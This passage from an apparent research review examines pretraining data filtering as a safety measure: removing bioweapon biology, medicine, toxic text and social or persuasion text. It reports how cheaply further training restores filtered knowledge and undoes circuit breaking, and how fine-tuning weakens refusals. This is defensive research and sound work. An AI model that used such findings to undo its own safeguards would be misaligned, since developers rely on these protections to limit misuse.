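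Researchers could test belief tracking directly by combining both methods. Following Misra and Mahowald, they would train one model without stories about mistaken people, another also without the suspected indirect evidence, and a third without an equal amount of random text. They could search for further indirect evidence with influence functions, because the log-odds score for the wine story has the same form as Dai's margin. But influence scores are useful only if the model can already do the task. Judging by parameter and token counts, training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 until it began to track beliefs would take about ten thousand times as much computation as training one of Dai's models.

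An experiment on writers' traits could be much cheaper, since even Radford's primitive model had learned to tell whether a reviewer liked a product. Researchers could train small models on encyclopedia articles, on forum posts, or on forum posts that don't mention mental states. They could then compare how well each model inferred the traits of people who wrote new posts.

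## What data filtering has achieved with scientific knowledge

In the grammar experiments, small models recovered much of what a filter had removed, but filters for scientific text have worked better. Researchers have trained models that know little about dangerous virology, or about medicine, yet do nearly as well as other models on most other subjects. These results are the best reason to think filtering could work for other kinds of text.

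### Removing biology that could help make weapons

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons and as much as usual about everything else. To filter the training data, they had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects such as modifying viruses. They also trained a classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the final model.

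They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" used only the list of terms and removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in the shorter stage that followed. The "weak filter" was the same during pretraining, but in the later stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, so it removed only 4.96 percent of that stage's documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same number of tokens.

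The filtering was deliberately crude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 98 percent recall but only 44 percent precision, so more than half of what it removed was harmless.

The main test used multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by guessing among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version and no better than chance on the second. Filtering did not lower their scores on 53 non-biology subjects, everyday physical reasoning or reading comprehension.

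The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the original questions, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out. A more capable model might piece together more from the remaining text.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, prevented models from using the abstracts this way. But no defense, alone or combined with others, worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

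O'Brien and colleagues also added documents full of false biology, hoping to mislead the model about whatever it still picked up, but this often raised its score on the weapons questions. They suspect that even false text made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better, which would be an example of learning from indirect evidence.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. They chose medicine because small models can learn enough of it to measure, and they tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field.

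Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. About 600 of these features responded to medical content, and a token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of the 600, so the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier that needed less compute, and this classifier labeled the full collection. In the version that worked best, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the language model to predict the placeholder.

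They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown (C/C₀) was about 30 with document filtering and about 7,000 with token filtering, which means the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

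A model's loss, its average prediction error, falls slowly as computation increases, so even a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19 percent higher. The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain, because it probably depends on extending a trend line. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so their largest model used roughly 900 times as much computation as their smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series.

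Other tests confirm that the models knew little medicine. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health in ordinary language, the token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering lowered accuracy on these questions less.

The token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions, but not on questions about other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also varied how much each filter removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. It still caused some loss, because models learn both subjects from some of the same text.

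### Errors in the labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and they flip a share *r* of its labels, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With *a* at 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but additional errors had less effect when the error rate was already high.

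A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision. Large enough models can still learn the other subjects from the remaining data. But performance fell on all subjects as the filter became more aggressive, so lowering the threshold either reduces general ability or requires much more computation. A classifier trained on labels for whole documents filtered only slightly less well than one trained on labels for individual tokens.

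Even a perfect classifier for medical knowledge could miss some of the text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove all such text, but they trained their classifier to recognize medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that indirect evidence can also improve an ability. Filtering out medical knowledge still worked well, presumably because answering a medical question depends so heavily on medical facts. The same approach would probably work less well for the ability to track beliefs.

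### Filtering larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They withheld text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, but kept text on virology. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the withheld subjects, while the difference on everything else stayed small.

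Roland and colleagues suggest that a filter deprives a large model of more than a small one because the large model already knows English well and can get better at predicting virology papers only by learning virology. In their explanation, a small model improves mainly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models trained to predict missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. They withheld all viral proteins and their close relatives from some models, and only the viral proteins from others. They then measured the correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results. Without a filter, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest models, which had 3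 billion parameters, than in the smallest. When only the viral proteins were withheld, the increase was 0.071, about a third as much. For other proteins, the correlation rose by 0.23 both without a filter and with this one.

When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. Models could not easily make up for a missing family by learning about another, but in the grammar experiments, models filled many gaps from related sentences. Whether a filter works seems to depend more on how much the remaining data has in common with what the filter removes than on the model's size.

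None of these models has more than 6.9 billion parameters, and the trend could reverse in larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. Developers of larger models say little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies mention filtering harmful text without explaining what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is fairly typical in its level of detail. Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data, and they leave detecting specific harms to future versions.

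### Undoing a filter

Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so filtering protects a downloadable model only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

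That is a large improvement over other defenses but not a large obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation for such retraining would cost less than $100. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that their retraining dataset is part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and that writing text about real weapons would require rarer expertise. This protection would be much weaker for subjects people write about freely, such as each other.

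Other experiments give very different estimates of how much retraining it takes.

| Study | Removed material | Parameters | Retraining | How the researchers measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | Answers to biology questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles on biology | 254 million | 85 million tokens | Predicting biology articles |
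| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, costing $47 to $79 | Predicting viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER* | Medical documents | 1.03 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Predicting medical papers |

The last figure is surprisingly low. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their training text that was most medical, yet the filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after reading about a novel's worth of tokens. They chose the training settings that restored each model fastest, as a determined attacker would, so the other figures may overstate how long a filter lasts. But predicting medical papers is an easier target than answering questions, because a model can improve quickly by learning how such papers are written. This figure may therefore exaggerate how quickly the knowledge itself returns.

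Glarou and Jaggi proposed a way to make the effect of filtering last longer. After every 50 steps of normal training on filtered text, they took one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to make medical text harder to predict. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01 percent of the amount of text in its pretraining data.

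A filtered model may regain lost ability without retraining on the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The filtered model had learned to apply information about other proteins to viral ones. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

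### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has had less success with toxic and other harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then trained every model in the same way to refuse harmful requests, gave it some harmless training in mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

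| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8 |
| Safest pages, plus harmful pages rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6 |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus lessons about why things are harmful | 20.0 |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly less safe, while rewriting them made it safer. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. However, removing the pages only modestly increased the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training, from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. Before that training, nearly all harmful requests failed regardless of which text the models were trained on. The added material had a much larger benefit, so the experiment is better evidence for adding good examples than against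 removing bad ones.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar result for toxic language. Models pretrained on more toxic text, up to 20 percent of the total, produced more toxic text when no one tried to prevent it. But attempts to reduce toxicity, by prompting the models or adjusting their internal activity, worked better on a model pretrained on 10 percent toxic text than on one pretrained on none.

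O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why filtering worked for them but not for Maini. When they tested Maini's models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. A model can acquire a tendency from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge. The model may also need to recognize a tendency in order to resist it.

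An experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests that a filtered model can recognize the removed subject by its unfamiliarity. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model was worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, but the task didn't require that distinction. Toxic text is harder to recognize by unfamiliarity because it consists mostly of ordinary words, which a filtered model has seen many times in other contexts.

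The division into knowledge and tendencies is plausible, but two things weaken the evidence for it. First, the experiments measured different outcomes. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer correctly, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it would go along with a request. A model can agree to explain how to make a weapon and then explain it incorrectly. Second, filtering can affect a tendency, since it reduced toxicity in models that had no further training. Problems appeared when researchers tried to control the model afterwards. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues and expect their results to extend to character traits and scheming, though they haven't tested this.

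Reasoning about beliefs and inferring what a writer is like are abilities, like answering medical questions, but they don't depend on a body of facts that appears in a few documents. In that respect they are closer to tendencies, so O'Brien's hypothesis would predict poor results from filtering them.

### Confining an ability to a removable part

Instead of discarding text, a developer can try to control which part of the model learns from it. In normal training, every document can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to make documents on a chosen subject change only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part.

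Shilov and colleagues improved the method. In each layer of a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only these parts. The researchers switched the same parts off while training on some of the other articles, so that the model would learn to work without them. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, and even worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. It still did better than the second of these models on the three neighboring subjects. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

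The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. This unlabeled text could change any part of the model. Yet after they deleted the parts reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved parts had learned Spanish from the labeled stories, the unlabeled stories mostly changed those parts too. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

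Roland and colleagues built a version with a separate small module for each subject and tested it on a model with 800 million parameters. A developer could use one model and switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. Producing their five versions of the model by filtering would have taken five times as much training. With complete labels, the modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. When the researchers labeled only half the text, the filtered models still had as much knowledge of the missing subjects as an unfiltered model has after 85 percent of its training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent, which is better but still a lot for a model that is supposed to lack that knowledge.

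Shilov's models were tiny by current standards, although less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in the larger ones. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation or break it down. They also point out that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily. Spanish and virology are fairly self-contained. But if reasoning about beliefs and following a story rely on mostly the same parts of the network, deleting a module for the first would damage the second.

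## How a filter for social text would work and what it would cost

A developer can remove medicine or Spanish from training data and leave most other subjects nearly intact. Social text is harder to separate because people mention beliefs, wishes and feelings whatever they are writing about, so the developer has to decide how much ordinary writing to remove. A mild filter would remove only the literature on psychology and persuasion. A stricter one would remove every sentence that mentions a mental state, and the strictest would remove all fiction, dialogue and personal writing.

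### Removing psychology and persuasion literature

The mild filter could work like O'Brien's filter for biology. The developer would collect terms such as "loss aversion" from textbooks, papers and sales manuals, flag documents that use several of them, and train a classifier to judge the flagged ones.

Existing labels for web pages would not help much. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, but psychology is not one of the topics. Mental health comes under "Health", and marketing comes under "Finance & Business", together with taxes and insurance. The developer would need to build a new classifier, which is fairly easy. Wettig and colleagues built theirs by having a large language model label a sample of pages, then training a much smaller model to imitate those labels.

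This filter would cover the first target, written knowledge about influencing people, and would probably remove most of the research findings. It would miss persuasion in practice, such as a shop's web page with the warning "only two left at this price", which uses a well-known sales technique without naming it. Filtering out all such pages would remove much of the commercial web. The filter would hardly affect the model's ability to reason about beliefs or guess what a writer is like.

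The model would lose knowledge that is useful in therapy, teaching and public health. It might also get worse at protecting people from manipulation. A consumer-advice page about phone scams describes the same tricks as a scammer's manual, so a classifier would probably flag both. A chatbot trained on neither might not recognize a caller who demands payment in gift cards as a fraud. The developer could exempt advice pages, but then the model would learn the tricks from them.

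### Removing sentences with mental-state talk

The second filter is meant to remove reasoning about beliefs. In its simplest form, it deletes every sentence that contains a listed verb, such as "think", "know", "want" or "remember".

These verbs are very common. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) gives word counts for the Pile, the open text collection used to train the Pythia models. "Know" and "knows" occur 142 million times, "understand" and "understands" 32 million times, and "remember" and "remembers" 18 million times. As a rough estimate, if the Pile has 300 billion tokens and the average sentence has 25, it has 12 billion sentences. These six words would then appear in at most 1.6 percent of them, if each occurrence is in a different sentence. The estimate leaves out "think", "believe", "want" and every past tense.

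Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 percent of sentences contain a mental-state verb and that every document has 30 sentences. If the verbs are spread at random, the share of documents with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A developer who discarded whole documents would therefore lose about 45 percent of them, or 87 percent if each document had 100 sentences.

In reality the verbs are not spread at random, so the loss would probably be smaller. Johnson, Ash and colleagues scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). Most documents scored near the bottom for how central a character's thoughts and motives are, even though the sample deliberately included extra stories. This suggests that talk about minds is concentrated in a minority of documents.

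Deleting single sentences would remove far less text but leave gaps. In "Maya thought the shop was shut. She turned round and went home," the filter would delete the first sentence and keep the second. To predict that Maya goes home, the model would then have to infer her belief from the rest of the story, which might train the very skill the developer wants to prevent. Or the model might just learn that people in stories often do things for no reason. Replacing single words with a placeholder, as Rathi and Radford did with medical terms, would leave similar gaps.

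The filter would also miss reported speech, corrections and explanations of behavior, all of which have helped children understand false beliefs. It would miss phrases like "to her surprise" and "he kept it secret" unless the developer added nouns and adjectives to the list.

The filter would also delete text that has nothing to do with manipulation, such as "We want to show that *n* is even" in a proof or "The server does not know the password" in a security manual. It would leave few ordinary requests, because people often phrase them as statements or questions about what someone wants or knows. A person asks "Do you know what time it is?" to be told the time, and a customer writes "I want to cancel my order" to get it canceled. A model that had never seen such sentences in pretraining would struggle with the messages people send to chatbots.

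### Removing fiction, dialogue and personal writing

Wettig's format labels are a reasonable starting point for the strictest filter. The developer could remove pages labeled as creative writing, comment sections, question-and-answer forums, personal blogs, personal "about" pages, user reviews and transcripts of speech. The developer would also have to remove pages labeled "Nonfiction Writing", because that label includes memoirs and obituaries.

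The topic labels would be a poor guide to what to filter. "Literature" covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while stories are labeled by subject, so an extract from a novel about a first date counts as "Social Life". Removing "Literature" would therefore leave most novels in the training data, even though it would remove essays about them.

Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that these formats are the right ones on average. The team measured how far a text presents events from a character's point of view. This correlated strongly (0.82) with how much the text dealt with the character's thoughts. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections, Reddit posts and old books from the free online library Project Gutenberg all scored high on point of view, while Wikipedia scored low.

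Scores vary widely around these averages, though. Across all the measures, scores within a single format were on average 89 percent as spread out as scores in the whole sample. Reddit posts varied even more than the whole sample. A filter based on format would therefore remove many pages that barely mention anyone's mind and keep some that are mostly about people's minds. Johnson and colleagues also trained a classifier that scores individual passages, which a developer could use instead. Its scores agreed only moderately well with human ratings, and it would have to process trillions of tokens.

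This filter has the best chance of affecting all three targets. It would remove most stories about mistaken people and many of the exchanges that show how a nervous or trusting person responds to pressure. But newspapers would remain, and a report of a fraud trial explains who misled whom and what the victim did as a result. Pages about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on point of view, so even a filter for characters' inner lives might leave them in. The remaining press releases, tutorials and scientific papers would also have different authors, so working out who was writing would still help the model.

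### How much social text would get through

No filter catches everything, and even a small share of missed text adds up in a very large training set. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5 percent of a trillion training tokens are social and that a filter catches 99 percent of them. Of the 50 billion social tokens, 500 million would remain. At about three words for every four tokens, that is 375 million words, nearly four times the 100 million words that researchers often use to imitate a child's experience of language.

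A 99 percent catch rate is also optimistic. Wettig's classifier matched the larger model's format labels on 91.8 percent of pages on average, and on only 80.5 percent in the worst format. These figures cover only pages that the larger model had labeled with confidence. Even on those, the larger model gave the same label only 97 percent of the time when Wettig and colleagues shuffled the order of the options. If a filter caught 91.8 percent of the social text, 4.1 billion tokens would remain instead of 500 million. The developer could catch more by removing doubtful pages too, but would also lose more harmless text.

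Language models need far more text than children do. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts a young child's experience at 10 to 100 million words and a modern model's training text at 1 to 10 trillion. The researchers trained small models on recordings from 20 English-speaking families, 2.8 million tokens in all. One of them, a small version of GPT-2, scored 67 percent on grammar but 50 percent, the same as guessing, on a test of world knowledge that included social situations. An amount of language that is enough for a child may therefore teach a model very little about people.

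For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a filter that removed 90 percent of the text about beliefs would leave about as much of it as an unfiltered model is trained on before it starts to do better than chance on false-belief tests. Removing 91.8 percent would leave only slightly less, while removing 99 percent would leave a tenth of what the 90 percent filter leaves.

So a very accurate filter might work on a model of this size, but only if the model learns about beliefs from social text alone, which the grammar experiments make doubtful.

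### Effects on stories, pronouns and helpfulness

A filtered model would predictably lose some of its ability to follow plots and interpret pronouns. Readers often need to know what characters believe to follow a plot, and they sometimes need the same knowledge to work out who a pronoun refers to. In "Ben didn't tell Sam about the party because he wanted to surprise him", "he" is Ben, because Ben is the one with a secret.

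Wettig and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how large the losses might be. They trained models with a billion parameters, each on 29 billion tokens chosen in a different way from a collection of 200 billion. For two of the models, they increased the share of topics or formats they expected to help on two general tests. For a third, they used an existing filter to keep only the most educational pages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three other tests. Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions, WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and ARC-Easy asks school science questions.

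| Training text | Social IQa | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 49.9 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| More of the helpful topics | 47.8 | 54.8 | 70.3 |
| More of the helpful formats | 47.4 | 56.9 | 65.8 |
| Most educational pages | 47.9 | 57.7 | 71.9 |

Choosing the most educational pages raised the science score by almost 10 points, lowered the social score by only 2, and slightly raised the WinoGrande score. This is encouraging about the side effects of filtering, but it suggests that filtering may not achieve its main purpose of keeping out social ability, because a model trained mostly on educational text kept nearly all of its social common sense.

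This evidence is limited because none of these selections was designed to remove fiction or conversation. These small models also had little ability to lose, since guessing would score about 33 percent on Social IQa and 50 percent on WinoGrande. A larger model could lose much more.

The strictest filter could also damage factual knowledge. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture of formats for a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, and the mixture they found contained extra academic writing and extra question-and-answer forums. The filter would remove those forums but keep lists of frequently asked questions and customer support pages, which answer questions without showing how any particular person asked them. A model could learn from such pages who normally pays for a boiler, but not that a student who apologizes for asking may need reassurance before she challenges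 her landlord.

### Training only on mathematics, code or synthetic text

A developer could start with text that has little social content, as in the "STEM AI" proposal, instead of filtering the web. Ordinary collections of mathematics and code would still contain too much of it. Mathematics problems often describe children sharing sweets, programmers leave apologies and complaints in their comments, and arguments can take up half of a forum thread about a bug. The developer would need formal proofs, or programs with no comments and meaningless variable names.

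Even code might teach a model something useful for tracking beliefs, because the models that Sahin and colleagues studied use some of the same components for copied lists in programs as for false beliefs. But those models had also been trained on ordinary text, so it isn't clear that code alone would produce the components.

A false-belief story in English could not test whether a model trained only on code can reason about beliefs, because the model would not understand English. Researchers could instead train one model on code and another on an equal amount of less structured data, such as weather tables, and then teach both the same modest amount of English. If the code model learned to follow false-belief stories sooner, but was no quicker at stories in general, that would suggest that code indirectly helps a model learn to reason about beliefs. A model that never learned English could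 hardly persuade anyone. It could still be useful for proofs, but not as a chatbot.

Synthetic text, which an existing model writes, gives the developer more control but isn't necessarily less social. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of GPT-4-written conversations between children and caregivers. With more text, these models improved more on word meanings and world knowledge than models trained on the family recordings. Such text could pass on whatever GPT-4 had learned about how people talk to each other.

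A developer could ask for chemistry textbooks instead, and that might help with the third target. A model learns to infer what a writer is like because different people write differently. If one model wrote all the textbooks in one style, there would be almost nothing to infer. But developers want variety in synthetic text, and the GPT-4 conversations were designed to cover diverse situations and vocabulary. Asking for textbooks in many different voices would again reward the model for inferring what a writer is like.

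### Training with and without "know" and "believe"

Training otherwise identical models with and without social text would be the most direct test of whether filtering works. Hu and colleagues describe a version that would remove words such as "know" and "believe", which they credit to Frank (2023), *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*. Frank (2023) also argues, in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, that open models could help explain how reasoning emerges, so the result could interest psychologists as well as AI developers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

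The results of just deleting the words would be hard to interpret, because the filtered models would also have less text and fewer stories. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, show how to design better comparisons. They trained small models on conversations between children and caregivers to study how a learner discovers that "Tommy laughed me" is wrong. One theory is that learners infer this from hearing "Tommy made me laugh", because the speaker could have used the shorter form and didn't. To test this, the researchers removed the "made me laugh" sentences from some models' training data and an equal number of other sentences containing "laugh", such as "he laughed", from others', so that all the models saw the verb equally often.

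Models trained without "made me laugh" rated "laughed me" as less acceptable, whereas the theory predicts they should rate it as more acceptable. The models had apparently treated the two patterns as related, so seeing one made the other more likely. When Wang and colleagues removed the "made me laugh" pattern for every verb at once, the results moved toward the theory's prediction, though the effect was weak. Filtering out one mental-state verb might likewise have a different effect from filtering out all of them, and it isn't safe to assume either effect in advance.

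An experiment on social text could use four filters, each with its own comparison.

| Filter removes | Comparison removes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| "Think" and "believe" followed by a clause that could be false | As many other uses of the same verbs, such as "think about it" | Does the grammar matter, or only the word? |
| All sentences with mental-state verbs | As many sentences with other verbs, equally common and from the same sources | Does a model need words for mental states? |
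| The same sentences, plus passages in which someone acts on a mistake | The same sentences, plus as many other passages from stories | Does a model need examples of mistaken people? |
| All fiction, dialogue and personal writing | The same number of tokens, chosen at random | Can a model learn about beliefs from the rest? |

The researchers would also train a model on the full text. If that model could not follow a false-belief story, the other results would be meaningless, so the cheapest versions of the experiment would not work. Wang and colleagues could use models with 115 million parameters because models that small can learn grammar. Rivière and colleagues found that the smallest OLMo 2, with about 1 billion parameters, scored around chance on false beliefs, so an experiment on beliefs would need a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens.

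By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A modern chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 117,000 hours and cost around $230,000 at $2 an hour. Training all nine models three times would cost about $6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford but few university groups could.

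A pilot study could use much less compute. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models with 50 million parameters, each on a different random mixture of topics or formats, in about 360 hours of chip time. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answers, because models this small rarely answer correctly. They then fitted a formula to predict this probability from the mixture. For mixtures not used in the fitting, the formula's rankings correlated at about 0.9 with the real results. Researchers could use the same method to find which formats most help models predict the endings of false-belief stories. They would need to test true-belief stories as well, since a model trained on more fiction might simply be better at predicting how any story ends.

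The main test could use the 96 passages from Trott and colleagues that end with an action, because a model that had never seen "thinks" would be at a disadvantage on the other 96. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by scoring only the incorrect sentence, whose pattern they had not removed, instead of the model's preference between the correct and incorrect sentences.

The researchers should also report false-belief and true-belief scores separately throughout training, because an average can hide changes in either one. Michaelov and Arnett found that at one stage their models got worse at sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know", apparently because they had begun to match the verb to the nearest noun, even as their average score rose. An average could also hide a general shift toward the original location, like the one that may have affected OLMo 2.

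Further tests would measure the filter's side effects on how models handle pronouns, indirect requests and stories in which no character is mistaken. They would also measure how well each model can still guess what the writers of new forum posts are like.

If the models without mental-state verbs did as well as their comparison models on the 96 passages, the second filter would remove text without any benefit. If only the strictest filter made a difference, a developer would have to give up fiction, conversation and personal writing to get any benefit. If even that filter made no difference, filtering would probably fail for larger models too, since they learn from more text. But a filter that worked on these models might not work on larger ones, which might learn the same ability from the little text that got through.

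## How social ability can be added after pretraining

Researchers could compare filtered models straight after pretraining, but developers train chatbots further before releasing them, using sample answers, practice tasks and people's judgments. Users then supply conversations and documents. Any of these could put back some of what a filter removed. Post-training raised some of OLMo 2's scores on false-belief tests, perhaps only by helping it use an ability it already had. If a filter had kept a model from learning that ability, post-training might still teach it.

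### Fine-tuning on social examples

In fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on examples of the answers it should give. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates false-belief stories for this purpose. It assembles plots from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or watching in secret, and records what each character knows. The correct answers come from this record. The program searches for plots that a language model gets wrong, and a language model can then turn them into readable stories.

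The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 79,700 of these examples. Each is up to 300 tokens long, so together they contain fewer than 24 million tokens. A filter that removed 99 percent of the social text from a trillion-token collection could easily leave in twenty times that much. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for OpenToM, which is scored from 0 to 1.

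| Test | Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Template stories about moved objects | 68 | 95 |
| Hi-ToM | Template stories with up to four layers of belief | 30 | 59 |
| BigToM | Stories written by a language model | 75 | 81 |
| OpenToM | Longer stories written by a language model | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | Conversations that people join and leave | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge and problem solving | 69 | 67 |

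The 27-point gain on ToMi is large, but ToMi's stories use only three kinds of action, all of which also appear in ExploreToM. The model improved much less on stories that differed more from its training examples, and not at all on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues suspect that FANToM's conversations were too long for a model trained on short stories.

Even the gain on Hi-ToM may not be typical. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on ExploreToM. Both answered more than 95 percent of new ExploreToM questions correctly, but their Hi-ToM scores fell, from 38.5 to 32.5 percent in the smaller model and from 43.6 to 34.2 percent in the larger. It isn't clear why Llama improved on Hi-ToM and Qwen got worse.

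Fine-tuning data may not teach a model much about false beliefs unless it is chosen for that purpose. Sclar and colleagues found that a high score on ToMi depended on having many training stories that required theory of mind. When they assembled plots at random, at least 78 percent did not require it, because the characters never came to believe different things.

Some researchers now add social examples on purpose. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains models with simulated users. Each user has a written report describing their goals, beliefs and emotions, how much they trust the assistant, and what raised or lowered that trust. Such material could teach a model to infer a particular person's state of mind.

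### Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model practices on questions and learns from its scores. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters practiced this way on questions with at most three layers of belief, and its score on Hi-ToM questions with four layers rose from 24 to 86 percent.

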